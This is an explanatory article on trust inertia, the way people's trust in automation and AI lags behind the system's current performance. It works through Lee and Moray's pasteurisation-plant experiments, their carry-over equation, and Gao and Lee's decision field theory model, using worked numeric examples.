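# Trust inertia: how past experience shapes reliance on automation and AI

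## What are trust, reliance and trust inertia?

People judge an automated system partly by how it behaved in the past, so their trust in it can lag behind what it does now. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, call this lag the inertia of trust. For example, a bookkeeper uses a program that sorts expense claims into the right accounts, and for a year it works well. Then a faulty update causes mistakes such as filing train tickets under office equipment. After two weeks of correcting them, she goes back to sorting the claims herself. The provider fixes the program three months after the fault began, and it sorts as well as it did before, but she keeps sorting by hand.

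She may be avoiding the program because she no longer trusts it. Or she may trust it again but have settled into the manual routine, or want no surprises before an upcoming audit. Avoiding it may also be reasonable, since a program that failed once because of an update can fail that way again. We need a few terms to distinguish these possibilities, and most of them come from research on older automation such as autopilots, ship navigation and industrial plants.

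### From belief to behaviour

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a machine or a person, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Both conditions matter, because trust would hardly be an issue if a program never made mistakes or if its mistakes did no harm. Reliance is the act of using the agent, such as letting a program sort claims. Lee and See treat reliance as all or nothing, which they admit is a simplification, and it fits current AI systems less well. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) separates delegation, in which the user lets the system's answer stand, from consultation, in which the user takes suggestions but makes the final decision. For example, a programmer delegates by accepting a line of suggested code unchanged and consults by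 asking for code and then editing it.

Lee and See connect the attitude of trust to the act of reliance using a chain from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs form attitudes, attitudes form intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. The bookkeeper believes that the program misfiled many claims in the spring. She may also believe, on a colleague's word, that the provider has fixed it. These beliefs make her wary. Her wariness is an attitude, which on this account is an evaluation that involves feeling as well as a count of errors. Because she is wary, she intends to leave the program off, and she does so unless something intervenes.

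Trust is one of several influences on a person's intention to rely on a system. Lee and See identify others, including workload (the combined demands of the person's current tasks), self-confidence (their belief that they can do the task without the system), perceived risk (their judgment of how likely and how severe the harm from a wrong outcome is) and the effort of getting the system going. Each of these can change reliance even if trust stays the same.

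A person can trust a system and still not use it. Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024), in *Trust Us*, give the example of a driver who says she trusts her navigation system to find the best route in rush hour but stays on her usual road. Lee and See mention operators who trust the automation and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on. People may also rely on a system they don't trust. A driver with a low opinion of the navigation system may still take the exit it suggests when an accident blocks every lane ahead, and a bookkeeper overloaded with year-end work may give her claims to a program she expects to get a third of them wrong.

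Researchers differ on which link of the chain they call "trust". Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's much-cited 1995 definition makes it a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which is an intention. Wisniewski and colleagues try to reconcile this usage with the older one, in which trust is an attitude. They rename the attitude "perceived trustworthiness" and define trust as the result of weighing it against perceived risk. Their scheme is coherent, but the older usage has an advantage for studying delays. If trust meant the intention or the act, every late return to a repaired tool would count as a delay in trust by definition, and the audit and the settled routine would be overlooked as causes. In *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023) call reliance a behavioural proxy for trust that generally rises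 and falls with it, but they add that the strength of the relationship varies widely.

"Trust" can also refer to a property of the machine, which invites confusion. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a paper on measurement in human-AI decision-making, distinguishes users' "perceived" trust from "demonstrated" trust, which is how well a system achieves the required performance in specific situations. A clearer name for demonstrated trust is capability, meaning how well the system can do the task at a given time. Reliability is the share of cases it gets right.

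### Matching trust to capability

Some invented figures help distinguish the next terms. Suppose the program normally sorts 95 out of 100 claims correctly, but only 60 while the fault lasts. The bookkeeper gets 85 right by hand, and knows it. Her trust can be represented by the number of claims she expects the program to get right, although an attitude is more than a forecast. She uses the program when that number is above 85. This follows a classic view, described in *Belief Updating and Delegation*, that people decide whether to delegate by comparing their trust in the automation with their confidence in themselves. After she goes back to manual work, she still runs the program alongside and checks its results each week.

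| Moment | Program gets right, of 100 | She expects | She sorts | Trust and reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 95 | 95 | with the program | calibrated; appropriate use |
| One week into the fault | 60 | 88 | with the program | overtrust; misuse |
| Three months into the fault | 60 | 62 | by hand | nearly calibrated; appropriate non-use |
| One week after the repair | 95 | 69 | by hand | undertrust; disuse |

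Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the automation's capability. Overtrust is trust that exceeds capability, and undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, is trust that falls short of it. Misuse and disuse are behaviors. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley defined misuse as overreliance on automation and disuse as its neglect or underuse. They also defined abuse, in which designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the consequences for human performance.

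Overtrust does not always lead to misuse. They occur together in the table only because the bookkeeper's decision depends solely on her expectations and her own accuracy. A bookkeeper who expects 75 correct claims from a program that delivers 60, but still sorts by hand, overtrusts the program without misusing it. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), an account of why people respond differently to AI chatbots, therefore ties trust to use too closely when it traces misuse, disuse and abuse to miscalibrated trust. Lee and See more carefully say that inappropriate reliance depends "in part" on how well trust matches capability.

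Temporal specificity describes how closely trust follows changes in capability over time, whereas calibration describes trust at one moment. When temporal specificity is high, trust changes with the system's moment-to-moment fluctuations, and when it is low, trust reflects only long-term changes. The bookkeeper's trust has fairly low temporal specificity. Her expectation is close to the truth in the two rows where the program's behaviour has been steady for months, but it is off by more than 25 claims in the two rows that follow a change.

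Suppose her program also reads the dates off receipts, and that it still got 99 out of 100 dates right during the fault. If she keeps using the date reader but avoids the sorting, her trust has high functional specificity, because it is tied to a particular function. Someone with low functional specificity has a single level of trust in the whole program. If that level matched the program's average accuracy across both functions during the fault, it would be about 80 out of 100, which is too high for the sorting and too low for the dates.

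Lee and See also measure resolution, which is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. A colleague whose expectation dropped from 80 to 75 while the program's performance dropped from 95 to 60 has poor resolution. Waiting will not correct her expectation, whereas the bookkeeper, who has low temporal specificity, reaches the right level late. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) adopts all these measures for coding assistants. Functional specificity seems especially useful there, because an assistant that completes single lines well may be poor at reorganising a large program.

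### Dispositional, situational and learned trust

How fast we can expect trust to change depends on where it comes from. Hoff and Bashir (2015) reviewed the experiments that followed Lee and See's article and divided the variation in trust into dispositional, situational and learned trust. In their summary, Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues point out that these three types also suggest measuring trust over different time frames.

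Dispositional trust is the general tendency to trust automation that a person has before encountering a particular system. It varies with personality, culture and age. *Neural Correlates of Trust in Automation* describes it as "reasonably static". *Remotely seeing is believing* allows that long-term experience can shift it, but a bad month with an expense program should barely change it.

Situational trust can change within minutes. *Trust in automated vehicles* links it to a specific situation and time, such as an overtaking manoeuvre, and to weather, light and road conditions. A driver may trust a car on a dry motorway and distrust it on a wet road an hour later without having learned anything new about it.

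Learned trust builds up from experience of a specific system. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* follows Hoff and Bashir in dividing it into initial learned trust, which exists before the first use, and dynamic learned trust, which forms during the interaction. What the bookkeeper had heard about the program before she installed it belongs to the initial kind. Her year of good results and her bad spring shaped the dynamic kind, which is the main place to look for inertia because the system's performance is supposed to change it.

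Hoff and Bashir's scheme differs from Lee and See's in counting a person's mental load among the sources of situational trust. Lee and See treat workload as an influence on the intention to rely that is separate from trust. When a busy operator hands over a task, this can count as a rise in trust under Hoff and Bashir's scheme but only as a rise in reliance under Lee and See's. Separating trust from reliance, as Lee and See do, lets researchers ask whether the operator's opinion of the system changed.

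### Trust inertia

Trust inertia is the dependence of present trust on earlier trust and earlier performance, which makes trust lag behind what the system does now. The idea took numerical form in studies of a simulated pasteurisation plant in the early 1990s. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, later built it into a model whose central equation is short:

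*T*(*n*) = (1 − *s*) × *T*(*n* − 1) + *s* × *B*(*n*) + noise

*T*(*n*) is trust at step *n*, *B*(*n*) is the person's current belief about the automation's capability, and *s*, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the new information. When *s* is 1, earlier trust has no effect. The smaller *s* is, the more trust carries over from the previous step.

The bookkeeper's expectations in the table follow this rule, with no noise, one step a week and *s* set to 0.2. Each week her trust moves a fifth of the way towards what the program has just done. After one week of the fault it has fallen from 95 to 88. After two it is 82, below her own 85, so she stops relying on the program. After the repair it rises from 62 to 69, then to 74, and passes 85 only in the sixth week. The remaining gap halves about every three weeks. Lee and See call the quantity that sets this pace the time constant of trust, and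 they equate it with temporal specificity. In these terms, inertia is why temporal specificity is low.

She takes two weeks to leave and six to come back because the level at which she switches, 85, is much closer to 95 than to 62. Her trust moves by the same fraction in both directions, so this is not hysteresis, a delayed response that depends on the direction of the change. In hysteresis, trust itself would follow a different course when falling than when recovering. An observer who sees only when people quit a tool and when they return cannot tell which of these is happening.

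This example also depends heavily on the assumption that she keeps looking at the results. If she had switched the program off, she would not have seen any new performance, and her trust could have stayed at 62 indefinitely.

Inertia is easy to confuse with a low disposition to trust. A colleague of the bookkeeper who has always had a low opinion of software might have expected 62 correct claims from this program on the day it arrived. Three months into the fault, both would give the same number if asked. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) notes that two people can have equal trust at one moment and still differ in how their trust changes. Only repeated measurements can distinguish them. For the same reason, *More Than a Feeling* separates a person's propensity to trust automation from the trust they learn with one system.

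Habit is harder to separate from trust inertia because it produces the same behaviour. By summer the bookkeeper may open her spreadsheet each morning without considering the program. If someone asks what she expects of the program and she answers "about 95", her trust has recovered but her reliance has not. Lee and See write that trust and reliance both have inertia, so a slow return to a tool proves little about trust unless someone has also asked the user about it.

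Complacent monitoring means checking a trusted system too seldom, and it mostly causes trouble when the system gets worse. Lee and See note that people may watch highly trusted automation less often, so their trust can keep growing despite occasional faults. A week into the fault, a complacent bookkeeper would still have expected 95 correct claims because she had not checked. The bookkeeper in the table had checked, and expected 88. The complacent bookkeeper would learn something new from a list of misfiled claims, whereas the one in the table already knows about the errors and weighs them against a good year. In practice, complacency and trust inertia reinforce each other, since existing trust affects how closely people check.

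### Adaptive AI and adaptive automation

So far the program has changed only through a fault and its repair, but many AI systems change routinely. An adaptive AI is a system whose behaviour changes during its use, through learning, personalisation or updates by its provider. *The User-In-Context Framework* singles out systems that remember earlier sessions and change their behaviour over time in response to the user. It argues that the classic accounts of trust in automation miss this two-way influence. The objection has some merit. Lee and See described a loop in which trust affects use and use affects trust, but they also held that machines, unlike people, do not adjust to how others see them.

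Adaptive AI differs from "adaptive automation", an older term that Lee and See use for automation that shifts a task between manual and automatic control according to the capabilities of the person and the situation. For example, an expense program with adaptive automation might hand the sorting back to the bookkeeper for ten minutes every morning and take over again when she is busy, while its accuracy stays at 95%. An adaptive AI might do the sorting all day, but its accuracy could change from 95% to 60%, or from 60% to 95%, within a week.

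## How was the lag between trust and performance measured?

Measuring a lag in trust requires a record of how well the automation worked and how much people trusted it at each point in time. Most studies don't record trust this way. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* describes the usual practice as a questionnaire at the end of an experiment, which can show that people trust a reliable system more than an unreliable one, but not how long they took to form that opinion. In an experiment published in 1992, John Lee and Neville Moray asked people how much they trusted the system after every trial. Later modellers still refer to the equation they fitted to the results.

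### The juice plant

Participants ran a simulated plant that pasteurised orange juice. They could set each of its two pumps and its heater by hand or leave it to an automatic controller. Each person completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust from 1 to 10 at the end of every trial. Lee and Moray measured the plant's performance by its efficiency, which is total output divided by total input.

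*Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (Dekarske, Kong and Joshi, 2024) quotes the instructions, which asked participants to assess the plant's predictability and dependability, and their faith and trust in it. Predictability, dependability and faith come from psychologists' work on trust between people. Dekarske and colleagues suspect that this wording led participants to tie their trust to the plant's performance and disregard outside causes. If so, the ratings are closer to judgments of how the plant was running than to the broader attitude that Lee and See define.

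Lee and Moray then made a pump fail, on a single trial one day and on every trial another day. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* places the faults at trials 26 and 40, so the lasting one probably began around the start of the third day. According to Raeth and Reising (1998) in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, a US Air Force report on which Lee and Moray both commented, the faulty pump kept running but did not deliver the amount the operator had asked for. The average error was 15, 20, 30 or 35%, with random variation around it. A pump set to 10 units with a 20% fault might deliver about 8 or 12.

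Trust rose slowly while the pumps worked and dropped sharply after the faults. In his doctoral thesis on the same plant, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee (1992) also reports that the effects of both transient and continuous faults spread over several trials.

The transient fault is the clearer test of inertia. The pump worked as well on trial 27 as it had on trial 25. If trust depended only on current performance, participants would have given about the same rating on both trials, so a lower rating on trial 27 most likely reflects something they carried over from trial 26. The continuous fault is harder to interpret, because participants can learn to compensate for an error that stays the same. A rating that rises during a long fault could mean that trust is slowly adjusting, or that the plant is running better.

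### The equation

Lee and Moray first used ordinary regression to predict the trust rating on each trial from the faults and the plant's performance on that trial. Both mattered. But a regression of this kind treats trial 27 like trial 25, because the pump was working on both. They therefore turned to a time-series model, which also uses values from the trial before. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues write it as:

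*T*(*t*) = φ₁*T*(*t* − 1) + *A*₁*P*(*t*) + *A*₁φ₂*P*(*t* − 1) + *A*₂*F*(*t*) + *A*₂φ₃*F*(*t* − 1) + *a*(*t*)

*T*(*t*) is the trust rating on trial *t*, and *T*(*t* − 1) is the rating on the previous trial. The coefficient φ₁ is the share of the previous rating that carries over into the present one. *P* is performance and *F* is the size of the fault. *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the weights of present performance and present faults, while φ₂ and φ₃ adjust for performance and faults on the previous trial. The last term, *a*(*t*), is random noise.

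Raeth and Reising give the fitted values. With their products multiplied out and the noise left off, the equation becomes:

*T*(*t*) = 0.570 *T*(*t* − 1) + 0.062 *P*(*t*) − 0.013 *P*(*t* − 1) − 0.740 *F*(*t*) + 0.296 *F*(*t* − 1)

Performance is a percentage of the best the system could do. Lee and Moray coded the four fault sizes from 1 to 4, so the smallest fault lowers trust by 0.74 points on the trial where it happens and the largest lowers it by 2.96. A 10-point drop in performance lowers trust by another 0.62 points.

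The effect of the carry-over is easiest to see if we leave out the terms for the previous trial's performance and fault and set φ₁ to 0.5. Suppose an operator's trust has been steady at 8 and a transient fault lowers it to 6. The pump works normally on the next three trials, but her trust only rises to 7, 7.5 and then 7.75, because half of the shortfall carries over from each trial to the next.

Engineers describe this kind of decay by its time constant, the time an effect takes to shrink to about 37% of its starting size. A carry-over of 0.5 gives a time constant of 1.4 trials, and Lee and Moray's carry-over of 0.57 gives 1.8 trials. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues call the φ coefficients themselves "time constants", but in both uses a larger φ₁ means that trust changes more slowly. In Gao and Lee's later equation, 1 − *s* has the same role as φ₁.

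In the full equation, the effect of a transient fault fades faster than it would from carry-over alone. The table shows how many points of trust a fault removes, assuming the plant's performance score doesn't change.

| Trial | Carry-over of 0.5 alone | Fitted equation, 35% fault on one trial | Fitted equation, 35% fault that continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault begins | 2.00 | 2.96 | 2.96 |
| One trial later | 1.00 | 0.50 | 3.46 |
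| Two trials later | 0.50 | 0.29 | 3.75 |
| Three trials later | 0.25 | 0.16 | 3.91 |

One trial after a transient fault, 17% of the initial loss of trust remains. Without the term for the previous trial's fault, 57% would remain, but that term is positive and restores 40% of the original loss. The effect of poor performance fades more slowly. If the same fault also cut performance by 20 points, that drop would lower trust by 1.24 points at once and by 0.45 on the next trial. A continuing fault eventually lowers trust by about 4.1 points, with nearly three quarters of the loss on the first trial. The lag that Lee and Moray measured was therefore fairly short, at least when counted in trials.

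These coefficients are better for calculating changes in trust than its level. The equation as Raeth and Reising print it has no constant term, and with perfect performance and no faults, predicted trust settles at about 11.4, above the scale's maximum of 10.

The model also uses the same carry-over for losses and gains, so when a long fault ends, trust climbs back at the same pace at which it fell. After a short fault, a linear equation with one carry-over can produce a sudden drop in trust followed by a recovery over several trials. A graph with that pattern is therefore weak evidence that people give more weight to failures than to successes. Later models relax the assumption of a single carry-over. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) switches between sets of linear coefficients, so that good and bad performance can have effects of different sizes.

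The equation goes back only one trial. Moray told Raeth and Reising that he and Lee had tried adding the trial before that, and that it made the fit no better. Kelly, Boardman and colleagues (2003), in *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems*, a review written for European air traffic management, conclude that "only the one or two most recent experiences" affect trust once people have started work. This is about right for the size of a transient fault's effect, since the fault has lost 90% of its direct effect after two trials. But older experience still counts in the equation through earlier levels of trust. Trust on trial 30 contains 57% of trust on trial 29, which contains 57% of trust on trial 28, and so on back to the start. Lee and Moray found that earlier trials added no information once they knew the last rating and the last trial's performance and faults.

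### From ratings to use

The lag described so far was measured from people's ratings of their own trust. Reliance can also lag for reasons other than trust, such as the bookkeeper's manual routine, so researchers have to record it separately.

Lee's thesis contains the experiments that separated the two, and he and Moray published work on the same question in 1994. Participants rated their trust in the automatic controllers and their self-confidence in manual control, and Lee compared these ratings with how they divided the work between themselves and the automation. His model of use had the same general form as the model of trust. It predicted a person's present use of a controller from their earlier use, their trust, their self-confidence and an individual bias, meaning a lasting personal leaning towards automatic or manual control.

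Across the three automatic controllers, the model explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in how people used them. Lee found that the model also described how operators used the automation in a further experiment with different faults. He also found that the individual biases matched the operators' general attitudes towards automation, which makes it more plausible that the biases are real traits rather than statistical artifacts.

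These percentages describe the whole model, including the biases and earlier use, so they do not show how much of the behaviour trust explains. Earlier use alone can predict much of it. If an operator switches a pump between automatic and manual only three times in 50 trials, someone who knows nothing about her trust can guess that she will repeat her previous choice and be right 46 times out of 49. We should therefore expect a high percentage whenever people seldom change what they are doing, whether from trust, habit or indifference.

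The experiments support a narrower claim. Trust and self-confidence together corresponded to how operators divided the work, but operators' use of automation also persisted in a way that these two factors did not explain.

### Could the carry-over be an artefact?

A positive carry-over can appear in data from people whose trust has no inertia. Suppose one participant's ratings vary randomly around 8 and another's around 4, each with a standard deviation of one point and no influence from the previous rating. If an analyst pools their data, each rating will correlate with the next at about 0.8, because high ratings tend to come from one person and low ratings from the other. Analysts usually correct for this by giving each person their own constant, as Lee's model of use does with its individual biases. The 1992 equation for trust has no such term, so part of a coefficient like 0.57 could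 come from stable differences between people unless the analyst averages or centres the ratings first.

Later researchers have dealt with this in several ways, each incomplete. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* analyses the change from one rating to the next, which cancels out a person's constant level of trust. Its 75 participants looked at pictures and then, over 40 trials, picked which of two images they had seen before. They chose on their own first, received a recommendation from an aid that was right 70, 80 or 90% of the time, chose again, and rated their trust in the aid. Trust rose after the aid's successes and fell after its failures, so differences between people can't fully explain the trial-by-trial changes seen in the plant. But a change score measures only the size of each change, not how long it lasts, so it can't confirm or correct the 0.57.

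Dekarske and colleagues came closer to testing the carry-over itself. They had 80 people search a grid for odd-looking circles alongside a software agent that reported 20, 50 or 100% of those it had found. After each of 63 trials, participants rated their trust from 1 to 9. The researchers rescaled each person's ratings to run from 0 (their lowest) to 1 (their highest), so that someone who used only 6 to 9 could be compared with someone who used only 2 to 5. They then compared a regression on the agent's characteristics with a time-series model that also used the order of events. The time-series model was moderately better at predicting the next rating for the group whose agents changed in capability from trial to trial.

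That result supports a real carry-over, but it also suggests that the carry-over adds only a limited amount once the model includes the agent's present capability. The setup differed from the plant experiment, though. Participants worked with several agents, which they could tell apart by colour, so some of what carried over between trials had to carry over between agents.

Rescaling also doesn't account for differences in how fast people's trust changes. Dekarske and colleagues mention studies that sorted participants into "Bayesian decision makers", "oscillators" and "disbelievers" by how their trust changed over time. If people fall into groups like these, a single carry-over for everyone describes an average and may fit few of them. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* takes the most individual approach, fitting a separate set of coefficients for each supervisor.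 Its model can also use several past levels of trust, while Lee and Moray's equation uses one.

Averages can also mislead about the shape of a recovery. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) describes work in which an average person's trust stabilized over repeated interactions, following a curve that a first-order linear system could reproduce. Lee and Moray's carry-over gives the same kind of curve. But suppose a third of participants regain their trust on the first good trial after a fault, another third on the second, and the rest on the third. The average will rise in even steps, although no one's trust recovered gradually. Researchers need individual records to distinguish slow updating in each person from sudden recoveries at different times.

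### Asking the same question sixty times

People who rate their trust after every trial may remember their last answer and stay near it, either to be consistent or to save effort. The ratings would then show inertia even if trust itself had none. A ten-point scale may also hide small changes, since someone whose trust has slipped slightly may still choose the same number.

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* reduces the rounding by using a sliding scale, which the researchers converted to values from 0 to 100. Participants still rated their trust after every trial, though, and could aim for roughly the same spot each time. The paper also describes an experiment by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) in which people supervised an automated system through about 20 successes and one or two failures and gave only five ratings. Trust still fell sharply after the failures, so the drop does not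 depend on constant questioning. Asking less often disturbs people less, but five ratings are too few to trace the recovery trial by trial, and most of the evidence for inertia lies in the recovery.

Operators' behaviour can partly check their trust ratings, because it can be recorded without asking them anything. If operators return to automatic control over the same few trials in which their ratings recover, the ratings are more believable. Lee's finding that trust and self-confidence corresponded to use supports this check, but use also tends to persist, so it is not an independent measure of trust.

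### From the plant to other settings

An experiment that takes three days per participant can't easily include many people, and a small sample makes any coefficient estimate uncertain. Lee and Moray's participants were also inexperienced, as Raeth and Reising point out, and someone who has run a real plant for years might react differently to one bad trial. The later experiments are larger, but their tasks are brief and their participants are no more expert. In the grid search, each trial lasted 20 seconds and participants had about three minutes of training.

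Related work has at least found the same general pattern. Kelly and colleagues describe experiments by Lewandowsky and others in which participants ran a simulated process and could hand parts of it to automation. Faults reduced trust, and fault-free operation afterwards restored it. Dekarske and colleagues cite a driving-simulator study by Hu and colleagues (2019), in which people's trust responded to failures of automatic obstacle detection. The study's model includes a term for cumulative trust, so it also uses past trust to predict current trust.

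Applying the numbers to other systems is much harder. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues object that the 1992 equation applies only to the experiment it came from, because it needs a performance score and a fault score. To use it for the bookkeeper's expense program, someone would first have to decide whether filing a train ticket under office equipment is a fault of size 1 or size 4.

The carry-over also has no fixed length in minutes, because it is defined from one trial to the next. When Raeth and Reising adapted the equation to fighter pilots, they kept the 0.570, but each step was twelve seconds of flight, whereas in the plant it was a whole trial, with trials spread over days. A one-step memory would have lost most of its content within a minute of flight. They replaced the single previous value with a weighted average over many past steps, with a longer memory for experienced pilots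 than for novices, and added a term for danger. For a mission with two failures, for example, the model predicted that an experienced pilot's trust would fall to 46% of its maximum and then to 45%. No pilots had yet taken part in a test of the model, and Raeth and Reising acknowledge that experimental data do not support their extended fault scale.

Even within the plant, the equation assumes that every operator noticed the faults and the performance equally, because it uses the actual values of both. Another of Lee's experiments recorded which information operators looked at, and those who distrusted a controller monitored it more often. Two operators could therefore see different amounts of evidence about the pump during the same good trial. The equation has no term for attention, so that difference affects the other coefficients, perhaps the one for carry-over.

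## Why does trust lag behind what the system does now?

Lee and Moray's equation shows that trust lags behind performance, but a single carry-over coefficient can't explain why. Suppose technicians repair an automatic controller, and an hour later the operator is still doing its job by hand. She may have seen some good results since the repair but want more before she trusts the controller. The display may be so unclear that she can't tell good results from bad. She may already trust the controller slightly more than herself, but not enough to switch. Or she may have no results to judge, because the controller does nothing until she turns it on.

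In every case, an observer would see an operator who is slow to go back, but only some of these explanations involve trust that is slow to change. Gao and Lee's 2006 model has a separate term for each explanation, so it can show how much delay each one adds.

### Do people learn gradually?

The simplest explanation is that people learn only a little from each result. Gao and Lee compare trust to a preference that forms during deliberation, as information accumulates and each state depends on earlier ones. A person's starting attitude can therefore persist through a good deal of experience. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* reports an image-recognition experiment in which participants' general propensity to trust automation still predicted their trust in the automated aid after 40 trials, although the aid's actual reliability did too.

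Recent work on AI assistance suggests that individuals may learn less smoothly than this. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people worked with an AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures. On each trial, participants saw the AI's answer, decided whether to use it and learned whether it was correct. They then rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be correct in future. On 67.3% of the 7,200 trials, the rating did not change.

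Across all trials, people moved their reports in the right direction, but only about half as far as an ideal reasoner would have. On the trials where they changed their reports, they moved them about 95% as far. The average can therefore shift gradually towards the truth even when people mostly leave their reports unchanged and occasionally make large changes.

Biswas and colleagues found that surprise was the best predictor of whether people changed their estimate of the AI's chance of being correct. People were more likely to change it when the outcome was further from what they expected, so someone whose estimate is already 95% learns little from another correct answer. Some people never changed their estimates, even though these differed from the AI's actual accuracy by an average of about 30 points, both at the start of a task and at the end. Everyone else began with a similar error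 and reduced it to about 21 points.

The 95% figure probably overstates how well people learn, since it leaves out every trial on which they did not respond. As with the trust ratings in the juice plant, people may also give the same report despite a small change of mind, or just repeat their last answer. Biswas and colleagues say they can't distinguish these cases in their data from beliefs that really stayed the same.

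### The observation loop

Whether people learn gradually or in jumps, they partly control the evidence they learn from. Lee and See describe trust and reliance as a loop. People seldom use a system they distrust, so they see little of what it can do and their trust has little chance to grow. People who use a system see more of its successes, trust it more and keep using it.

The loop can magnify small differences in trust. Suppose two operators start work at a plant, and one trusts the automatic controller slightly more than her own skill while the other trusts it slightly less. The first switches it on, finds that it works well and trusts it more. The second runs the plant by hand and learns nothing new about the controller. After a month, their opinions of the same controller may be far apart.

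People may also check a system less often when they trust it highly, and so miss evidence of how well it is working. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They also cite experiments in which people monitoring reliable automation detected almost all of its failures when monitoring was their only task, but were poor at detecting them when they had other tasks to do. Experienced pilots also had trouble detecting failures while doing other tasks.

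These experiments don't isolate trust, because the groups differed in how much else they had to do. A busy person may check less often whatever she thinks of the system. Checking a reliable system only occasionally can also be sensible. Neville Moray has argued that operators may be weighing the effort of checking against the chance of a failure. Whatever the reason, an operator who checks one result in ten learns less about how the system is performing. She will probably miss an isolated fault, and she will take longer to notice a lasting one.

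The loop is harder to escape when trust is low. Someone who trusts a system too much can learn this from a serious failure, as the ship's crew did when they ran aground. Someone who has switched off a good system gets no such signal and has to try it again to find out that it works. Lee and See call this exploratory behaviour, in which people knowingly accept worse performance for a while to learn how the automation behaves.

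How much a person can learn about a system's performance without using it depends on what the system does. In Gao and Lee's example, an air traffic controller can watch how well the radar is working even when she doesn't accept its information. By contrast, people can see how well a photocopier's automatic sorter works only when they use it. Trust did not fully recover in the juice plant after the automation improved, and Lee and See suggest that one reason may be that the pump controller was hard to observe when it wasn't in use.

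### The model, step by step

Gao and Lee built their model on decision field theory, a psychological account of how people choose under uncertainty. A person's attention moves between possible outcomes, her preference for one option builds up, and she decides when that preference crosses a threshold. The original theory covers a single decision, but operators make a series of them, and each choice affects what they see before the next. Gao and Lee therefore added a rule for how beliefs change between decisions.

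At each step, the model first updates the operator's belief about the automation's capability. If she can observe the automation, the rule is:

*B*(*n*) = *B*(*n* − 1) + (1/*b*₁) × (*C*(*n* − 1) − *B*(*n* − 1))

*B* is her belief and *C* is the automation's true capability. *b*₁ represents how clearly the interface shows that capability. If *b*₁ is 1, her belief matches what the automation did on the previous step, but if *b*₁ is 10, it moves only a tenth of the way there.

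If she can't observe the automation, her belief moves towards her initial belief instead:

*B*(*n*) = *B*(*n* − 1) + (1/*b*₀) × (*B*(initial) − *B*(*n* − 1))

A large *b*₀ means she keeps her latest belief for a long time. When *b*₀ is 1, she returns to her initial belief at once.

The model then updates trust, using the equation from the first section:

*T*(*n*) = (1 − *s*) × *T*(*n* − 1) + *s* × *B*(*n*) + noise

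Self-confidence follows the same rule, with the operator's belief about her own manual skill, *B*ₘ, in place of her belief about the automation:

*SC*(*n*) = (1 − *s*) × *SC*(*n* − 1) + *s* × *B*ₘ(*n*) + noise

Gao and Lee use the same *s* for both, which they describe as a simplification. They also apply the visibility rule to manual skill, since an operator may learn how well she can run the plant only by running it herself.

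Finally, the model subtracts self-confidence from trust to get the operator's preference for automation:

*P*(*n*) = *T*(*n*) − *SC*(*n*)

She switches to manual control when *P* falls below −θ and to automatic control when *P* rises above θ. In between, she stays in her current mode. The threshold θ is the smallest difference between trust and self-confidence that will make her switch. Gao and Lee expect θ to be higher when a decision is important, complex or risky.

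The threshold produces hysteresis in reliance. A thermostat that turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21 works similarly. At 20 degrees the heating may be on or off, depending on whether the room last reached 19 or 21. Likewise, an operator whose trust equals her self-confidence may be using the automation or working by hand, depending on which she was doing before. Her trust itself has no hysteresis in this model, just as the bookkeeper's had none.

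### A worked example

Suppose an operator's trust in a controller starts at 0.9 and her self-confidence stays at 0.6. Let *s* be 0.5 and θ be 0.27, with no noise and a perfectly clear display, so that her belief equals the capability she has just observed. She switches to manual control when her trust falls below 0.33 and returns to automation when it rises above 0.87. The controller's capability drops from 0.9 to 0.2, then recovers as soon as she switches to manual control. For the table, suppose she can still see how well the controller would do while she works by hand.

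| Step | Observed capability | Trust | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | automatic |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.55 | automatic |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.38 | automatic |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.29 | manual |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.59 | manual |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.75 | manual |
| 6 | 0.9 | 0.82 | manual |
| 7 | 0.9 | 0.86 | manual |
| 8 | 0.9 | 0.88 | automatic |

She stops using the controller at step 3 and returns to it at step 8, the fifth step after the recovery. Her trust is already below her self-confidence at step 1, but she keeps using the controller for another step. After the recovery, her trust passes her self-confidence at step 5, but she works by hand until step 8. Returning takes longer than leaving because her trust has to reach 0.87, and it rises more slowly as it approaches 0.9.

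Now suppose that she can't see the controller's performance while she works by hand, and that *b*₀ is 50. Her belief is 0.2 when she switches to manual control, and each step then closes a fiftieth of the remaining gap to her initial belief of 0.9. Her trust is about 0.64 after 50 steps and 0.8 after 100, and she returns to the controller on the 157th step after it recovers.

She has learned nothing during those 157 steps. She would go back to the controller at the same time even if it were still broken, because she returns only as her old opinion gradually does. The wait also depends heavily on *b*₀. If *b*₀ were 1, she would return in five steps, as fast as if she could see the recovery. If it were 10 billion, a value Gao and Lee also tried, she would in practice never return.

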